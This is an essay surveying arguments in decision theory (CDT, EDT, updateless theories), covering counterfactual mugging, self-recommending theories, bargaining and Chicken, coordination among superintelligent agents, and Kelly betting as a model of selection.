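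Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed measure for ranking decision theories, even within a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure goes with a plausible theory.

One critic thought the termite letter would refute this view, since anyone could run the experiment on 1,000 people and see EDT lose. Suppose half the people have termites. Those who would pay lose $500,500 on average, while those who would refuse lose $500,000, so refusing looks better. But among the people who receive a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. The result therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts everyone or only those who receive a letter.

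The choice of which agents to count also separates updateless agents from updateful ones. In counterfactual mugging, payers do better on average than refusers if we count all agents, but worse if we count only those who saw heads.

A simulated tournament of many problems would not be neutral either, because someone has to decide how often each problem comes up. Frequent muggings would favour FDT, while frequent cases of Procreation, Schwarz's example of the man deciding whether to have children, would favour CDT.

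In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends testing decision theories by their success. He doesn't think the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because their success does not carry over to other problems. Applying his test therefore requires deciding which other problems matter.

Another critic of FDT doubts that good results support a theory's account of what an agent is. He invents a "genetic decision theory", which treats identical twins as one agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Twins who follow the genetic theory cooperate and do better than a pair of CDT agents, yet nobody would conclude that genes fix decisions. A reader answered that performance does count against the theory, since a follower would lose to a twin who reasoned differently. The critic agreed that the theory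 is bad, but said the fault is that it is wrong about twins. He thinks we likewise have to settle whether two computers running the same procedure are one agent before we compare winnings.

DiGiovanni and Clifton examine four things that people might mean when they say a rational agent "wins":

- It avoids choices that are certain to leave it worse off.
- Its results approach the best possible ones in the long run.
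- Its methods have worked in the past.
- It does what seems right in particular cases.

They argue that none of these gives much guidance. Many different priors avoid sure losses. Long-run guarantees hold only if the agent can keep trying, and past success matters only if the same causes will operate in future, which is a further belief that needs support. They conclude that an agent must also rely on principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses, that it accepts for other reasons.

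### Whether a theory has to recommend itself

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, looks for a test of decision theories that doesn't judge one by a rival theory's measure. He illustrates the usual kind of test with maximin, the rule of taking the option with the best worst case. An agent following maximin prefers a sure 1 to a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and also to a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. After both choices it has 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 whatever the weather. But maximin might do well enough in other situations to make up for this, and weighing good results in some situations against bad results in others itself requires a decision theory.

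Pettigrew therefore applies each theory to the choice among theories. A theory is self-recommending if it permits its own use, and self-undermining if it doesn't. Brian Skyrms had discussed the idea in 1982, and Meacham in 2010.

Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, all its verdicts about what is permissible would be right, including its verdict that using it is impermissible. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all right. Showing that a theory isn't self-undermining proves much less, since a theory that permits everything isn't self-undermining either.

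Savage's version of expected utility theory passes this test. It picks the option with the highest expected utility in each problem an agent might face, so no other rule can do better on average by the agent's own probabilities. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find in *Choosing How to Choose* that theories which make special allowance for risk fail the test under some kinds of uncertainty about which problems the agent will face.

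This result doesn't apply to the mugging. Savage's version assumes that the agent's options don't affect which state is actual, but the mugger's payment depends on which theory the agent uses. Before the toss, an agent that follows CDT or EDT would rather use a theory that pays, so its own theory fails the test. After seeing heads, it would rather use one that refuses, so its own theory passes. An updateless agent prefers to pay at both times because it judges by its fixed prior, though even its preference for its own procedure depends on assumptions like those in the tiling theorems. Requiring a theory to pass the test before the toss therefore favours updatelessness, but it also means judging success from the earlier standpoint, which is what the two sides disagree about.

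Pettigrew's argument from correctness is also less persuasive here. If an eccentric gave $1 million to anyone who came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the belief would be profitable to acquire but still false. A defender of CDT can likewise make MacAskill's point that the best disposition may lead to a wrong act. A defender of UDT can reply that the eccentric rewards the belief itself, while the mugger cares only about what agents would do.

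Soto wants a theory whose followers never need commitments. Sylvester Kollin thought this might beg the question against sophisticated choice, which is already dynamically consistent because its followers carry out every plan they make. Dai suggested asking instead whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated agent seems to fail this test, since before the toss it would change itself into an agent that pays. Kollin connected the test with Pettigrew's work but didn't think it was obvious whether sophisticated or resolute choice recommends itself. He thought the answer might depend on how one interprets them. Writers on resolute choice disagree about whether it means making an internal commitment or being sensitive to one's past in some other way.

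Wanting to bind one's later self isn't necessarily a defect. Schwarz regards committing in advance as uncontroversially right when it helps, but a later self who is bound no longer has a decision to make. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a similar view, time-slice rationality, which treats a person today and the same person tomorrow as separate decision-makers. The earlier one should bind the later one if that prevents a loss, but if the earlier one can't, the later one has no duty to act as though bound.

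*Extracting money from causal decision theorists* describes two scenarios in which CDT agents willingly lose money. In a case of this kind, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. She can't have predicted that he would take both, so at least one box holds $3, which means at least one has a 50 percent or greater chance of holding it. A CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box a buyer takes contains money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

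If he foresees this the day before, he will pay up to 25 cents to keep the seller away, even though he could avoid any loss by buying nothing. Calculating the average loss on the purchase requires treating the purchase as evidence about the box, which a follower of CDT rejects. The fee is harder to explain away, because he loses it for certain. Neither loss is an argument against updating, because an EDT agent that updates on everything declines the boxes and keeps its money.

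A decisive argument would need a premise about success that the losing side already accepts, and there may be no such premise. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales defends the view that rational permissibility is indeterminate between CDT and EDT, which are two ways of making the notion precise. If this view is right, whether to judge by the prior or by present beliefs could also be indeterminate, although that would need further argument.

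### How often learning does harm

Almost nobody expects to meet a predictor who tosses a coin and asks for $100. Soto agrees that such games are bizarre but claims that situations with an equivalent structure are the norm when agents interact strategically.

For example, A proposes how to split $10 with B, and both get nothing if B refuses. If B judges the offer on its own, she accepts even $1, because it is better than nothing. If A knows that she would refuse anything below $4, he offers $4. Refusing a $1 offer costs her $1, just as paying costs the mugged agent $100, but she gains when A foresees the refusal and offers more.

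The structure of the game alone doesn't make it better to ignore what one has learned. Suppose A recognises B's disposition with probability q, and offers $4 if he thinks she would refuse anything less and $1 otherwise. B expects 4q dollars if she is disposed to refuse low offers, and q + 4(1 − q) dollars if she is disposed to accept any offer. Refusing is therefore the better disposition only when q is above 4/7.

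In Chicken, prediction must be much more accurate for commitment to be the better policy. Suppose a rival swerves if he predicts that a driver will always dare, and dares if he predicts that she will look first and give way. If he is right with probability q, always daring is worth q − 10(1 − q) and looking first is worth (1 − q) − q. Always daring is better only when q is above 11/13.

| Situation | Accuracy above which a fixed response does better |
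|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | 55 percent |
| Dividing $10 | 57 percent |
| Chicken | 85 percent |

Soto says that any better-than-chance prediction produces the problem. The table shows that this claim is too strong at these stakes, and that a fixed response needs more accurate prediction when a misjudgment loses more. Prediction also costs money, and one reader noted that anyone offering a $1,000 prize would spend at most part of that sum on simulating the other party.

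The reader who favoured updating on calculations but not on observations asked Soto for a realistic negotiation in which an agent does better by ignoring what it has worked out. He thought Soto's bargaining examples looked more like cases where ignoring it leads to terrible decisions. Soto had pointed to commitment races, but learning is dangerous in a race largely because other agents have committed early, or might. If all the agents think before committing and expect each other to, the danger is much smaller. How often information is harmful therefore depends partly on which policies agents adopt, so agents can't treat it as a fixed fact when choosing a policy.

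Appel's algorithms require information traps to be fairly rare, and Soto too expects most strategic thinking to be safe.

The two sides have mostly argued from examples, but a rough count of how often each kind of case occurs would help more than further puzzles. In Soto's example of the quiz and the mugging, knowing the digit is worth an extra $100 in each quiz, and acting on it costs $450 in each mugging. Acting on it everywhere is the better default if quizzes are more than 4.5 times as common as muggings. For real negotiations, one would need to know how well the parties predict each other's responses, how much those predictions change their demands, and how often a fact that weakens a bargainer helps her elsewhere.

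### Whether capable agents would reach compatible policies

Even if harmful information is common, it may not matter much if capable agents find a way around it, as Yudkowsky expects them to. As Soto describes this view, superintelligent agents (those far more capable than people) will surely be clever enough to avoid wasteful conflict and reach outcomes where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

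Soto replied that intelligence helps reliably only when the task stays the same as the agent improves. A strong enough machine can count on beating a human at the board game Go, but not on beating a copy of itself, because any improvement also improves the opponent. The difficulty would have a limit only if Go had a winning strategy simple enough for a real machine to carry out. Soto thinks avoiding conflict resembles the game against a copy, because more capable parties find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share.

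One reader gave an example of how such trickery might work. Suppose a group of agents cooperate with anyone they take to be a copy of themselves, and stop once they are confident enough that they were mistaken. A rival who knows that threshold can cheat them just little enough that they never reach it.

This doesn't show that conflict will become more common. Ways to check promises could improve faster than ways to break them. Soto allows this, but regards it as an extra assumption that Yudkowsky's side needs to defend. Soto's comparison with Go is also imperfect. One player's win at Go is the other's loss, so the players can't both gain by cooperating, whereas both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash.

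Different priors and standards of fairness are a separate obstacle. Soto argues that agents can't settle these differences by appealing to the correct decision theory, because they may also disagree about what that is. Another reader thought people were expecting decision theory to do something it can do only in very simple situations, since a game with several players doesn't reduce to one player's choice. Soto agreed that the obstacle is fundamental, at least as theorists now model such games.

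In 2024 he gave rough probabilities for a set of optimistic claims, including that most superintelligent agents would converge on the same high level of updatelessness and that they would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. He thought the evidence clearly did not support a probability above 80 percent, and his own was below 50 percent. These are personal judgments about several claims at once, so they don't give a probability of conflict between any two agents.

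He also distinguished what an agent knows from how hard its situation is. A newly built AI with today's knowledge of game theory would find a few commitments clearly good, a few clearly bad, and most uncertain. It would later know much more, but so would the agents it dealt with. Its designers could still help by teaching it things they already consider safe to know, such as safe Pareto improvements.

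Researchers could test part of this by giving bargaining programs different priors, making all the programs more capable together, and checking whether damaging failures become rarer. A steady decline would support Yudkowsky's expectation. It would be weaker evidence about agents far more capable than those tested, especially agents that had to commit before learning anything about each other.

### Whether selection favours agents that update

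Competition might determine which agents remain, even if argument doesn't settle which are better. Soto suggests that updateful agents might outlast updateless agents, whom he compares to gamblers who bet everything on their prior being right.

The comparison comes from the theory of repeated bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can make even-money bets that win 60 percent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so staking everything every round maximizes expected wealth. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of winning ten times in a row is about 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰).

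The Kelly rule instead maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines how fast wealth grows over a long series. For a stake of a fraction f, the rule maximizes

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The maximum is where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. A gambler who follows the rule stakes 20 percent of current wealth each round.

| After ten rounds | Stakes everything | Stakes 20 percent |
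|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | $619 | $148 |
| Median wealth | $0 | $122 |
| Chance of having any money left | 0.6 percent | 100 percent |

Even here, who has won depends on the measure. If 1,000 gamblers of each kind play separately, about six of those who stake everything will probably survive, with $102,400 each. They will be by far the richest, and on average their group will hold about four fifths of all the money. After 20 rounds, the chance that any of the 1,000 who stake everything is left is below 4 percent. Selection favours the cautious gamblers in a long enough contest, but a short contest among many can leave most of the wealth with a few reckless ones.

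A more basic fault in the analogy is that the two gamblers have the same beliefs and learn the same things, and differ only in what they maximize. Whether an agent bets recklessly depends on that goal, not on whether the agent updates. An updateful agent that maximizes expected money stakes everything in each round, while an updateless agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its money chooses the Kelly stake as part of its policy.

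Soto's comparison makes more sense for an agent that commits to daring on a poorly founded prior. He says updating is closer to playing for the best worst case, because an agent that responds to its rival's move can always avoid conflict. This holds only if the agent sees that move in time, so two agents that move at once can still collide.

A gambler's odds also stay the same however he bets, while rivals can adjust to how an agent chooses. This supports the counterargument, which Soto also gives, that rivals may exploit updateful agents until those agents have lost most of their resources. Suppose a driver starts with 10 units and plays ten rounds of Chicken. If every rival dares because he knows she will give way, she loses 1 unit each round and ends with nothing. If she always dares instead, and each rival yields with probability 0.95, she has about a 60 percent chance of avoiding a crash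 in all ten rounds and doubling her stock to 20. If the rivals yield only half the time, that chance is about 0.1 percent.

Which driver lasts therefore depends on which others are playing, and that changes as drivers drop out. Soto left open what selection would favour in AI training, in dealings between agents on Earth, or in encounters between civilisations from different galaxies. He also thought it conceivable that a superintelligent agent's decision theory would depend mostly on accidents of its training and history.
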